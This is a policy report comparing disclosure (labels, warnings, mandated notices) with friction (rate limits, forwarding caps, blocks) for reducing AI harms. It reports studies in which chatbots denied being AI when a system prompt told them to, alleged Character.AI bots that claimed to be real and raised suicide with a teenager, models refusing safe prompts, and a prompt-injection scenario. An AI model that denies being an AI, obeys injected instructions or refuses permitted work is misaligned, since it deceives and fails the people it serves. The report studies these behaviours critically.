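# Friction and disclosure as ways to reduce harm from AI

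## Two ways to reduce a harm from AI

Companies that build AI systems, platforms that carry their output and governments that regulate both have two broad ways to make those systems less harmful. The first, disclosure, is to tell people, for example, that a video is synthetic, that a claim is false or that a program is about to delete a folder. The second, friction, is to change the system so that a harmful act becomes slower, harder, less visible or impossible.

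The choice between friction and disclosure arises for many harms. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the harms of using AI into six kinds: false and misleading content, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Misinformation has the longest record of such measures, because Facebook began attaching warnings to disputed stories in 2016. Cyber misuse, such as using a model to find and exploit flaws in software, involves opponents who try to get around safeguards. AI agents, which carry out tasks like sending email or editing files for a user, raise the problem of supervising programs that work faster than the person overseeing them.

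Disclosure here means giving people information without changing the system or their options. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) trace governments' use of it back at least to the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, and call it lighter-handed than ordinary regulation because it relies on information instead of enforced standards. For online content, disclosure mostly takes the form of labels. A veracity label marks a claim as false, disputed or missing context. An origin label marks content as made or altered by AI, but *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that this doesn't show whether the content is true.

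Friction is a looser term. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) use it in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* to mean design measures that make sharing more cumbersome. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) also include anything that reduces an action's reach, whether or not users can see it, in *The case against efficiency*. This report uses the term more broadly still, to include outright blocks. It covers demotion (ranking a post lower so that fewer people see it), rate limits (caps on how often someone may do something), capability gating (giving some of a model's abilities only to users who meet a condition) and staged release (giving a model to a small group first).

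| Area | Disclosure | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | A "made with AI" label under a video | A cap on how many contacts can receive a forwarded message at once |
| Cyber misuse | A bulletin warning companies about AI-written phishing emails | A model that searches for software flaws only for users with a verified identity |
| AI agents | A log, open to the user, of every file the agent has changed | A setting under which the agent cannot delete files |

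The forwarding cap is a real case: WhatsApp set its limit at five contacts.

### The mixed cases

Many measures combine friction and disclosure. Garland and colleagues find that the accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether news is true before sharing it, fits six categories from earlier typologies, including "slow" and "contextualize". They also suggest that nearly any measure against misinformation adds a little friction. That may be right, but if any added friction were enough to classify a measure as friction, almost no measure would count as disclosure. A more useful rule is to count a measure as friction if much of its protection remains when people ignore the words, and as disclosure if the protection disappears.

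*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared a note beside a search result with a full-page warning that the user must click away. Forty students looked up facts on Google, with a warning attached to one of two suggested sources. Half the students got the note and half got the full page. Students went on to the flagged site in 33 of 40 encounters with the note and in 18 of 40 with the full page. In a second study, with 238 online workers and eight versions of the full page, people consulted another source in 86% of the rounds with a warning and 19% of the rounds without one.

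The wording made no significant difference. One version showed a skull and the sentence "WARNING: This website is dangerous", and hardly anyone understood from it that the problem was false information. Liberal participants who saw it went to another source 85% of the time, compared with 87% for the version they understood best. Only 39 encounters involved the best-understood version, too few to rule out a modest advantage, and another source was always a click away, which would make any obstacle look more effective. In the student study, participants who understood the warning turned to another source more often (21 of 38 encounters, against 13 of 42), but most of them had seen the full-page warning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of understanding from that of interruption. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may come from friction rather than informed decisions,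 so the click-away warning counts as friction here.

An approval prompt requires the user to allow or refuse an action an AI agent is about to take. Although it halts the agent, as friction would, it counts as disclosure because the protection depends on the user's judgement. Someone who doesn't want to deal with a click-away warning can turn back and pick another search result. With an approval prompt, the careless response is to press "allow", because refusing holds up the user's own task, and the agent then does what it would have done anyway. An exception is an agent that reaches a prompt at night and waits until morning, because the halt itself then provides protection. How well users judge in practice is a question for experiments.

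An accuracy reminder can be either friction or disclosure. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. In the most common version, people rated the accuracy of one neutral headline, then said how likely they were to share each of a series of others. The reminder gave no information about those later headlines. Intentions to share false headlines fell by 10%, and intentions to share true ones did not change significantly, whereas a plain obstacle should have reduced both. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), people assessed the same headlines they might share, and sharing of true headlines also dropped, though by less than sharing of false ones. A reminder that users can scroll past is therefore loosely a form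 of disclosure, since it directs attention but adds no facts, while a question they must answer before every post is friction.

The effect of the passing reminder is also fragile. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, found no effect in a first replication sample of 701 people, and a small effect only after pooling that sample with data from 882 more people.

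### Who has to act

Information reduces harm only if someone acts on it, and a measure may depend on three kinds of people. An unwitting audience doesn't know that the video they see is fabricated or the voice they hear is cloned. A willing user wants a good outcome but may mistakenly pass on a falsehood or approve an agent's bad idea, while an adversary wants to cause the harm.

Kaiser and colleagues draw on research on security warnings that divides the response into five steps: a person must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, be motivated to heed it, and act. Audiences and willing users can fail at any step, and designers can often help. Of the 20 students who got the note beside the search result, 13 did not realise that they had seen a disinformation warning, and a larger icon or plainer words might have helped them. Redesigning a warning will not motivate an adversary to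 heed it, since someone who writes a phishing email already knows that it is fraudulent. Weil and colleagues similarly suggest that, even for ordinary consumers, a ban may be more suitable than disclosure when people would respond to the information in different ways and some of those responses would leave an unacceptable hazard, as with mercury in food.

Information can still reach the adversary's targets. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish measures that "defang the wolves" from measures that "armor the sheep", and recommend the second kind where possible. A bulletin about phishing is of the second kind, and it depends on the employee who reads it. A safeguard often depends on someone other than the person who causes the harm. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads and proposes to carry out. If an approval prompt then appears, the safeguard depends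 on the user, who may err.

Friction does not require the adversary's cooperation, but it gives the adversary a reason to look for ways around it. Curl and Rozenshtein count this among the drawbacks of restricting capabilities, citing Chinese firms that responded to US export controls on chips by developing models that need less computing power.

Security researchers use "disclosure" in another sense. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a software flaw privately to the program's maintainer, who can repair it, before publishing it. Researchers deliberately delay telling users because attackers would read an early notice too. This practice has little in common with a label or a warning, so it always appears below under its full name.

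### A common yardstick

To compare a label with a rate limit one needs a single quantity, and harm averted will serve:

harm averted = H × c × e × (1 − s)

H is the harm that would occur without the measure. Coverage, c, is the share of harmful cases that the measure reaches. The effect when applied, e, is the share of harm the measure removes in those cases. Substitution, s, is the share of the averted harm that comes back by another route, for instance when a blocked user moves to a different model.

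Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose a label reaches 30% of harmful posts, removes 10% of the harm where it appears, and loses 10% of that gain to substitution. It averts 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, or 2.7% of H. Suppose a limit on forwarding reaches 90% of cases, removes 25% of the harm there, and loses 40% of that gain to substitution. It averts 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.135, or 13.5% of H, five times as much as the label. Putting the label on every harmful post would still avert only 9% of H. The limit would do no better than the original label if substitution reached 88%, which could happen where determined attackers have other tools. Other inputs can reverse the ranking, so most of the dispute between the two classes is about the values of c, e and s.

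Coverage is easy to overlook. MIT Sloan, the management school, describes a study of vaccine-related links on Facebook in which David Rand and his colleagues combined the harm per view with the number of views. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view but drew only 0.3% of 2.7 billion views. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total. One Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died after a vaccination got more than six times the views of all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. If those estimates hold, a label that cancelled the effect of every flagged post would remove only about 1/47, or 2%, of the combined effect. The estimates also show that c should weight cases by the harm they do rather than count them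 equally.

Public health has a similar formula in the RE-AIM framework, which *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women* applies to a programme in Zambia. The framework treats impact as the product of five interacting factors, including reach and effectiveness. It has no term for substitution, which matters more when the problem involves an opponent.

Neither formula includes the burden on people who meant no harm. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, began requiring users who reported a "suspicious person" to describe behaviour and clothing, not only race. Garland and colleagues relay unpublished company figures showing that racial profiling fell by 75% and the number of users who gave up on filing a report rose by 50%. Presumably, some of the abandoned reports would have been useful.

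### Stand-ins for harm

Researchers can seldom observe H. They measure something closer to hand and let it stand for the harm.

Studies of labels usually measure belief, which leaves out what people do. Pennycook and Rand note that people can be quite good at telling true headlines from false ones when asked, but hardly use this ability when they share. Without a reminder, average willingness to share was 0.341 for false headlines and 0.396 for true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A label could therefore correct a person's belief without changing their behavior.

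Sharing is closer to the harm, but most experiments record only what people say they would share. Even data on actual shares don't show who saw the post or whether it affected them.

Traffic, meaning counts of posts, views or forwards, comes from real platforms and is hard to fake in a survey, but it doesn't measure the content of the posts. Jahn and colleagues built a simulated social network in which users sometimes hit an obstacle before resharing. With the obstacle alone, the number of posts fell and their average quality stayed the same. This result follows almost directly from the model's design, since the obstacle affects good and bad posts alike, but a cap on forwarding does the same. Having fewer false posts reduces harm if each one does separate damage, but helps much less if readers' feeds fill up with the same mixture as before. When every user who met the obstacle also learned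 to choose posts by quality, and the obstacle stopped only one resharing attempt in ten, average quality rose by more than a third.

For AI models and agents, the natural thing to count is blocked actions, which are requests that a model refused or steps that a classifier (a model that sorts requests or actions into allowed and blocked) stopped. This count includes harmless requests, and Curl and Rozenshtein cite a benchmark on which language models refuse some plainly safe prompts. It also omits the attacks that got through. The count may rise because the filter improved or because there are more attackers.

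Studies of belief and sharing estimate e for people who saw the measure, but not c. Data on traffic and blocked actions come closer to estimating c × e, but only for one platform or one model. None of these four outcomes captures substitution, where the harm recurs somewhere the investigator isn't counting.

### Three positions

Supporters of disclosure think people should get the facts and keep the choice, because a platform or developer that restricts speech or use decides for everyone. Supporters of friction think protection should not depend on people paying attention, and some want regulators to require friction in the design of platforms. They can cite Garland and colleagues, who judge that measures aimed at individuals work less reliably at scale than changes to a platform's structure. Others support combining the two because each reaches cases the other misses. Similarly, the Max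 Planck Institute for Human Development's *Empowering Individuals* (2024) presents nine kinds of help for individual users and also calls changes to algorithms, moderation and economic incentives essential.

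## The case for disclosure

AB 2013, a California law on generative AI, is a good example of what supporters of disclosure want. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law does not ban any data or limit what a model may do or who may use it.

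Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to suspend it while the case continues. He gave considerable weight to consumer choice, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He accepted as legitimate that someone with a medical question may want to know whether a model's developer used medical data, and that someone else may avoid a model because they suspect political bias in its sources. He also saw no sign that the statute was meant to censor models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a brief in support of the law, adds that people also need this information as citizens, because a few large companies control what the public knows about systems that affect public debate.

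Supporters also argue that disclosure places little burden on developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, points out that developers already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. It adds that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. But xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's lawyers say xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

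Another argument for disclosure is that it can start before anyone agrees on what counts as harm. A regulator could require a hiring model to select applicants from different groups at similar rates, for example within 80% of each other. But a general-purpose model may write essays, summarise court transcripts and do things its developer never planned for, and a fair outcome is different in each case. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends disclosure instead of prescribing outcomes. Companies that supply models would reveal whom they supply, and companies that build products on those models would reveal who uses them, so that others can step in once the context is clear. A rate limit or a block requires someone to decide first what to limit. The drawback of disclosure is that the harm continues until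 somebody acts on the information.

### Readers other than the user

Most users will never open a summary of training data, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on them. Bommasani and colleagues favour publication because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often among the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Governments also need the information when they buy AI systems, write rules for them or decide where to send their few inspectors. Publicity might also change what companies do without any inspection, since a developer with weak safeguards would stand out. But there was little to compare in 2024, when an index of 14 major developers gave them average openness scores of 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release.

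The California Report's main historical example is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The manufacturers' own research confirmed that cigarettes were harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually made their internal documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

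This supports the argument about accountability, because the documents mattered once courts and attorneys general could use them. It gives less support to labels. From 1966 every American cigarette packet carried a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", a line the companies had lobbied for to avoid a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "necessary but insufficient" for informed choice, and want outsiders to check what companies publish.

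There are also examples from AI. Raman and colleagues report that audits found racial disparities in predictive policing systems, which led to public outcry, and that the authorities then suspended or substantially changed those systems. They describe such cases as "a handful", and because an audit tests the system, it may reveal things that the maker's own statement would leave out.

### Restaurant grades

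The best-known success of disclosure outside AI is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In January 1998 the county began to grade restaurants A, B or C and to have them display the grade on a card in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. A later analysis, *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations* (2005), put the fall at 13.1%. The LA County Department of Public Health gives the 20% figure on its website.

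The fall in admissions didn't survive a closer look. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more than five times as many hospital records, from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders. In its ideal form, that comparison is:

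effect of grading = (ΔF in Los Angeles − ΔF elsewhere) − (ΔD in Los Angeles − ΔD elsewhere)

ΔF is the change in logged admissions for foodborne illness after January 1998, and ΔD is the same change for other digestive disorders. The first bracket removes statewide trends in food poisoning, and the second removes anything that affected digestive admissions in general in Los Angeles. The method works only if admissions in Los Angeles and the comparison area would otherwise have changed in parallel.

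They wouldn't have, because one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California a few years earlier, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. The 2003 study had also left a term out of its statistical model, which in effect assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions moved together outside Los Angeles. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues used Southern California as the comparison and restored the missing term.

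By then, nearly thirty jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, had adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators had cited the hospital finding in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and diners, so those may still be right. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% by 2003, and Jin and Leslie estimated that an A raised a restaurant's revenue by 5.7% while a C cut it by 1%. But scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more generous, so they are another indirect measure of harm. Results for other kinds of report card are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research in which ratings of nursing homes had a "minimal" effect on patients' choices, and a study of heart surgery which concluded that report cards left patients worse off overall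 because of how hospitals selected patients.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

A chatbot's disclosure that it is an AI is much easier to suppress than a restaurant's card, which the owner must display and an inspector can check from the street. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should always say it is an AI when a user asks directly. It favours this over regular reminders because many people enjoy role-play and don't want interruptions, while anyone in doubt can still find out by asking. Like Bernal's ruling, the proposal respects people's choices.

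The group, most of whose members work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested whether existing models behave this way. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", and combined them with 35 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before a user's first message. They repeated each combination ten times, which made 7,000 text conversations per model. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a model from the voice company Hume. They also used GPT-4o to grade all the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 99% of a sample of 200. Both lies and evasive answers counted as failures to disclose.

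| System prompt | Instruction, in brief | How often models said they were AI (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Be helpful | Almost always for most models, much less often for Hume's |
| Role-play | Be Sarah, aged 28 | Under 50% for most models |
| Immersive | Be Sarah and never break character | Lower still |
| Adversarial | Be Sarah and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The role-play result is perhaps more worrying, because it can occur without bad intent. A company that gives its customer service bot a name and an age may unknowingly stop it from disclosing that it is an AI. Longer descriptions of the character generally lowered disclosure rates further.

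Gausen and colleagues also tried to fix this in the OpenAI and Hume models by adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the system prompt. Under adversarial instructions, the disclosure rate stayed below 25% and was often zero. The tests covered single questions in English on models older than today's leading ones, so current rates may differ. Still, the experiment shows that a high disclosure rate under ordinary conditions is a poor guide to what a model will do when the company running it wants to hide that it is an AI.

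In these tests, one sentence was enough to remove the disclosure built into a model. This weakens the argument that such disclosure is better than a badge on a web page because the company using the model can't remove it. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to treat honesty about their identity as a rule that no system prompt can override, or adding a filter that catches false answers. Either would restrict the company that deploys the model, while the user would still only receive information. This kind of disclosure also depends on the user asking, and Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that the victim of a ransom scam with a cloned voice may never think to ask.

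### What a government may compel

A state could require disclosure by law, and several laws already require some form of notice. In the United States, however, the First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech, including laws that require someone to publish information. A disclosure requirement therefore interferes with the speech of those who must disclose, even if it leaves users free to do as they like.

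Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to ask for information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and to keep the burden on companies reasonable, because courts are more likely to uphold such mandates. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three First Amendment tests. The quoted phrase comes from the most lenient, which most disclosure laws pass. Under the intermediate test, which applies to commercial speech, the state must show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

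Bernal was inclined to think the training-data summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he used the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has seldom applied the lenient one outside cases about misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but he also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and, according to Popular AI, had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending.

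Courts have read "uncontroversial" more narrowly since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had required from crisis pregnancy centres. In later rulings that Sokhansanj and Arnold describe, judges treated scientific disagreement as controversy and ruled against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. A federal appeal court also blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. The same court had allowed a notice about mobile phone radiation in 2019, so the boundary is unclear. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more comfortable with statements about how a product works than with statements that it is dangerous.

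If they are right, the disclosure mandates most likely to survive in court are those least directly about harm. The law can probably require a developer to list its data sources, but a duty to warn that its model may mislead patients would be harder to defend. This also weakens the claim that disclosure can begin before people agree on what is harmful, since that is true of neutral facts but not of warnings, which require a good deal of agreement first.

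### The failure of mandated disclosure

The main objection to disclosure comes from two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who have called it a "spectacular failure". They argue that people do not read the disclosures the law requires, do not understand the ones they read, and do not use them when making decisions. Adding more information makes this worse, because each new notice leaves less attention for the others. American home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which have not stopped predatory lending. In the earlier formula, a mandate can bring coverage close to 100% and still avert almost no harm, because the effect when applied is close to zero.

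Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once called the Los Angeles grades an "emblem of simplification", although they later expressed doubts about the 20% fall. Ho and colleagues showed that those doubts were justified.

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept much of this record but blame how legislators design disclosures. They identify three fallacies and describe each as a gap.

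The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its data includes copyrighted works, but for a large model, that tells her little she didn't already know. She needs to be able to submit a drawing and get a yes or no, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. The summaries published so far are consistent with that finding. Popular AI describes those of OpenAI and xAI as lists of broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. The remedy is to choose one clear goal and require the information that serves it, or to develop technical tests for a work's presence that don't expose the whole dataset.

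The enforcement gap is the difference between what disclosure rules require and what companies do. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, the usual model for "nutrition facts" about AI. When the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agency later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A frank summary could lead to a copyright suit that costs far more, so a developer might sensibly prefer the fine. Shen and colleagues recommend a lead agency with enough funding, penalties in proportion to the violation, a standard format, and no demands for facts that nobody can verify.

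Finally, the impact gap arises when published information doesn't change behaviour. Readers may not understand a disclosure, or may have no alternative if every good model uses the same kind of data. Companies may also comply in unhelpful ways. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, since a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. Shen and colleagues want legislators to write disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else, and to revise the rules as companies find ways around them.

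Ben-Shahar and Schneider could accept the first two gaps without weakening their objection, because a precise and truthful document still does no good if nobody reads it. Only the impact gap concerns readers, and the main remedy for it is to find different readers. That seems right as policy, but it concedes their objection for ordinary users. It also gives up part of the argument from choice, since the user now relies on a journalist or regulator to decide what is worth knowing.

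Another difficulty is that if every failed disclosure counts as badly specified, no failure can count as evidence against disclosure itself. A well-designed disclosure that measurably reduced a harm would settle the matter, and for years the Los Angeles restaurant grades seemed to be one. They were simple, backed by inspections, and visible to diners when they chose where to eat. The evidence that the grades changed behaviour still stands, but the evidence that they reduced hospitalisations has not held up.

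The reply is strongest where the harm is slow, the company is identifiable and somebody has power over it, as the attorneys general eventually had over the tobacco companies. Biased decisions and the misuse of personal data can fit that description. Fraud usually doesn't, because a journalist's investigation takes months, while someone who gets a call from a cloned voice has to decide within minutes.

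## The case for friction

Disclosure does little when people don't read the notice, already know the facts in it, or intend the harm. Friction can work in all three cases because it doesn't depend on what anyone reads or believes, just as a speed bump slows drivers who ignore the signs.

*Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) is a long legal argument for requiring friction online, and its main example is the speed bump. Frischmann and Benesch apply the idea first to the "I agree" button. People meet so many online contracts, and have so little power to change them, that reading the terms is a waste of time, so clearer terms won't help much. They suggest instead that courts refuse to enforce such a contract unless evidence shows that the customer thought about its most important terms. A company could produce that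 evidence by making people wait before they click, or by asking a question they can answer only if they have understood the terms.

The proposal would also make the company, rather than the customer, bear the loss when a customer skips the terms. At present, the company usually only has to show them. The change would give the company a reason to find out which designs make people stop and think.

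Frischmann and Benesch use "friction" even more broadly than this report does, and count product labels as an example. But they add that disclosure alone is usually not enough.

### Speed bumps, checkpoints and sludge

Frischmann and Benesch compare kinds of friction by asking six questions: what burden each adds, how it affects the people who encounter it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies, and who decides. The table gives most of the answers for three of their examples. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The iPhone column describes the main switch for location tracking.

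| | Speed bump | CAPTCHA | iPhone location switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost it adds | Delay, and a jolt that grows with speed | A task, with no entry until it is done | A warning and a second tap |
| When it applies | Always | On first access | Only when turning tracking off |
| Purpose | Safer streets | Keeping programs out | Keeping tracking on |
| Who decides | Local government | The website's owner | Apple |
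| Who bears an unfair share | Cyclists, ambulances | People with visual or cognitive disabilities | People who want privacy |

A speed bump makes speeding uncomfortable but lets drivers choose how fast to go. A CAPTCHA is closer to a sobriety checkpoint, which stops every driver to find the few who are drunk. Checkpoints are the most important kind of friction against adversaries, because time to reflect won't slow them down.

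Friction can also cost an adversary far more than it costs an honest user. Some password systems impose a wait after each wrong guess and lengthen it each time. Suppose the wait starts at one second and doubles:

total wait after n wrong guesses = 2ⁿ − 1 seconds

If a login delay starts at one second and doubles after each wrong password, someone who mistypes three times waits a total of seven seconds. A program that guesses wrongly 20 times waits 12 days, and one that guesses wrongly 30 times waits 34 years. No warning could separate forgetful users from guessing programs so well, but the delay does not stop an attacker who has stolen the right password. Developers who reserve a model's hacking abilities for vetted users rely on similar reasoning, and their restriction likewise does not stop an attacker who gets hold of a vetted user's account.

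The iPhone switch shows that friction can also serve the company that designs it. Turning tracking on takes one tap on a green button, while turning it off brings up a warning and then a confirmation in red. Critics call this kind of friction sludge, and companies also use it to make orders hard to cancel. Frischmann and Benesch propose that regulators limit one-sided friction as well as require the useful kind. A regulator might require grey menus and a separate choice for each app. Sludge is a reason not to leave friction to companies, but it also suggests that friction works, since companies presumably make cancelling hard because fewer people then cancel.

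Friction also burdens honest users. A CAPTCHA can shut out some disabled people entirely, and others give up when they see one. Frischmann and Benesch reply that nobody wants speed bumps on every street, and that opponents should measure the drawbacks and compare them with the benefits instead of assuming that any delay is wasteful. That seems fair, but it applies equally to supporters. Frischmann and Benesch concede that there are large gaps in the evidence on how well such measures work, partly because the companies that try them seldom publish the results. They suggest, for example, that a TikTok screen that warns of sensitive content and steers viewers towards skipping the video may make some people more likely to watch.

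### The time, place and manner of speech

In the United States, a law that requires friction on a social network has to comply with the First Amendment, just as disclosure laws must. Frischmann and Benesch argue that many such friction laws could, because they resemble the rules cities have long applied to noise and parades.

The legal idea goes back to *Cox v. New Hampshire* in 1941. A group of Jehovah's Witnesses had marched through Manchester, New Hampshire, without the licence that state law required for parades, and the Supreme Court upheld their fines. A city may regulate the time, place and manner of a march, the Court reasoned, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, because liberty itself depends on public order. In 1989 the Court allowed New York City to insist that concerts in a park use the city's own sound system and technician, since the aim was to control the volume and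 not the choice of music. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

- The government can justify it without reference to the content of the speech.
- It is narrowly tailored to a significant public interest.
- It leaves people ample other ways to communicate.

A rule that passes the first condition gets the intermediate test described earlier. One that fails it gets strict scrutiny.

Frischmann and Benesch think the comparison fits because these cases are mostly about reach. The park's neighbours objected to being unable to avoid the music, not to the music itself. Online, "time" can mean how long a message takes to arrive, and "place" how visible a post is. "Manner" covers tools such as the forward button, the "like" and the endless feed. A law that capped forwarding, as WhatsApp has done voluntarily, would limit reach in roughly the way a volume limit does.

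They also consider a law that would let messages between close contacts through immediately, hold those between acquaintances for some seconds, and hold those between strangers for some minutes. Another option they consider is a five-second delay on all international internet traffic, but they admit that it would probably fail the intermediate test, because a government would struggle to explain why it needed five seconds rather than two.

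The first condition is strict. Since *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* in 2015, a rule counts as content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, even when it takes no side. The Supreme Court softened this a little in 2022, when it upheld a Texas city's rules on advertising signs. A legislature could therefore require friction after people have forwarded a message a certain number of times, but not because the message is about vaccines. A law that required TikTok's warning would count as content-based, because somebody has to judge which videos are sensitive.

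Legislatures can most easily require friction that applies to a message whether or not it is true. The obstacle in the simulation by Jahn and colleagues worked this way, and it reduced the number of both good and bad posts. Disclosure mandates face a similar trade-off in court.

In a 2020 essay for the Knight Institute, Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, proposed a more selective form of friction. Platforms would pause a post once its circulation passed a threshold, until a person had checked it against the law and the platform's own rules. Few posts spread that far, so reviewers could concentrate on those with the most readers. Although the pause would apply regardless of content, the reviewer would judge what the post says, so a law requiring both might well face strict scrutiny. According to Frischmann and Benesch, Goodman thinks that even milder measures, such as the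 content-blind prompts and screen-time alerts in a Senate bill called the Nudge Act, would probably not survive a legal challenge.

Reviewers would also catch only what they were looking for. Fact-checkers had not flagged the widely read Chicago Tribune article about a doctor's death, for example, so a reviewer applying their standard would probably have released it.

Pausing popular posts would give a platform's staff a good deal of power over public debate, and the same objection applies to any friction that a few large companies control. Frischmann and Benesch respond by returning to the example of speed bumps. Pennsylvania's handbook on calming traffic sets out a process with a local advisory committee, a study of the street and an evaluation afterwards, whereas online companies choose their measures in private. Public oversight would help, but it would shift some of the power to the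 state. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, worries that governments may use friction as a substitute for law, so that citizens lose the procedures that go with lawmaking. Frischmann and Benesch say they share this concern. Friction can also be harder to notice than a ban, because a user whose posts spread slowly may never find out why.

### The Character.AI case

Some people may understand a notice and come to harm anyway. *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* (Subramanian, 2026) bases this argument on the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. According to her lawsuit, a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones* told him that it loved him, held sexual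 conversations with him and repeatedly brought up suicide after he had mentioned it.

The app did carry a notice, in small text: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Subramanian thinks more reminders would not protect someone who already knows they are talking to an AI when it begins to reinforce harmful thoughts, because people stop noticing reminders and because the problem may be emotional dependence rather than a mistaken belief. She wants companies to have a legal duty of care towards their users, which could include guardrails in the product and a route to human help.

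Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges instead that, like many children his age, he was not mature enough to understand that the character wasn't real. It also accuses the company of failing to give adequate warnings. If so, a better notice might have helped. But the complaint also quotes a Google paper, co-written by both founders of Character.AI, on people's tendency to treat human-like systems socially "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". If that is right, a notice can correct the belief that a character is real without changing the attachment to it.

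A chatbot may also contradict the notice. The complaint alleges that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. In a separate complaint about therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected that bots promised confidentiality while the companies' terms allowed wide use of what people typed. After Garcia sued, Character.AI displayed a plainer disclaimer, "This is an AI and not a real person" (Michigan Public, 2024). It also added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention hotline when self-harm comes up.

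Garcia's lawyers alleged that the company had put no "friction, or barriers to access" in the way of minors, such as an age check or a paid subscription. They said the company could also stop characters from calling themselves "I", remove the dots that suggest a person is typing, restrict explicit material to adults, and give clearer warnings. They were therefore arguing for both friction and disclosure.

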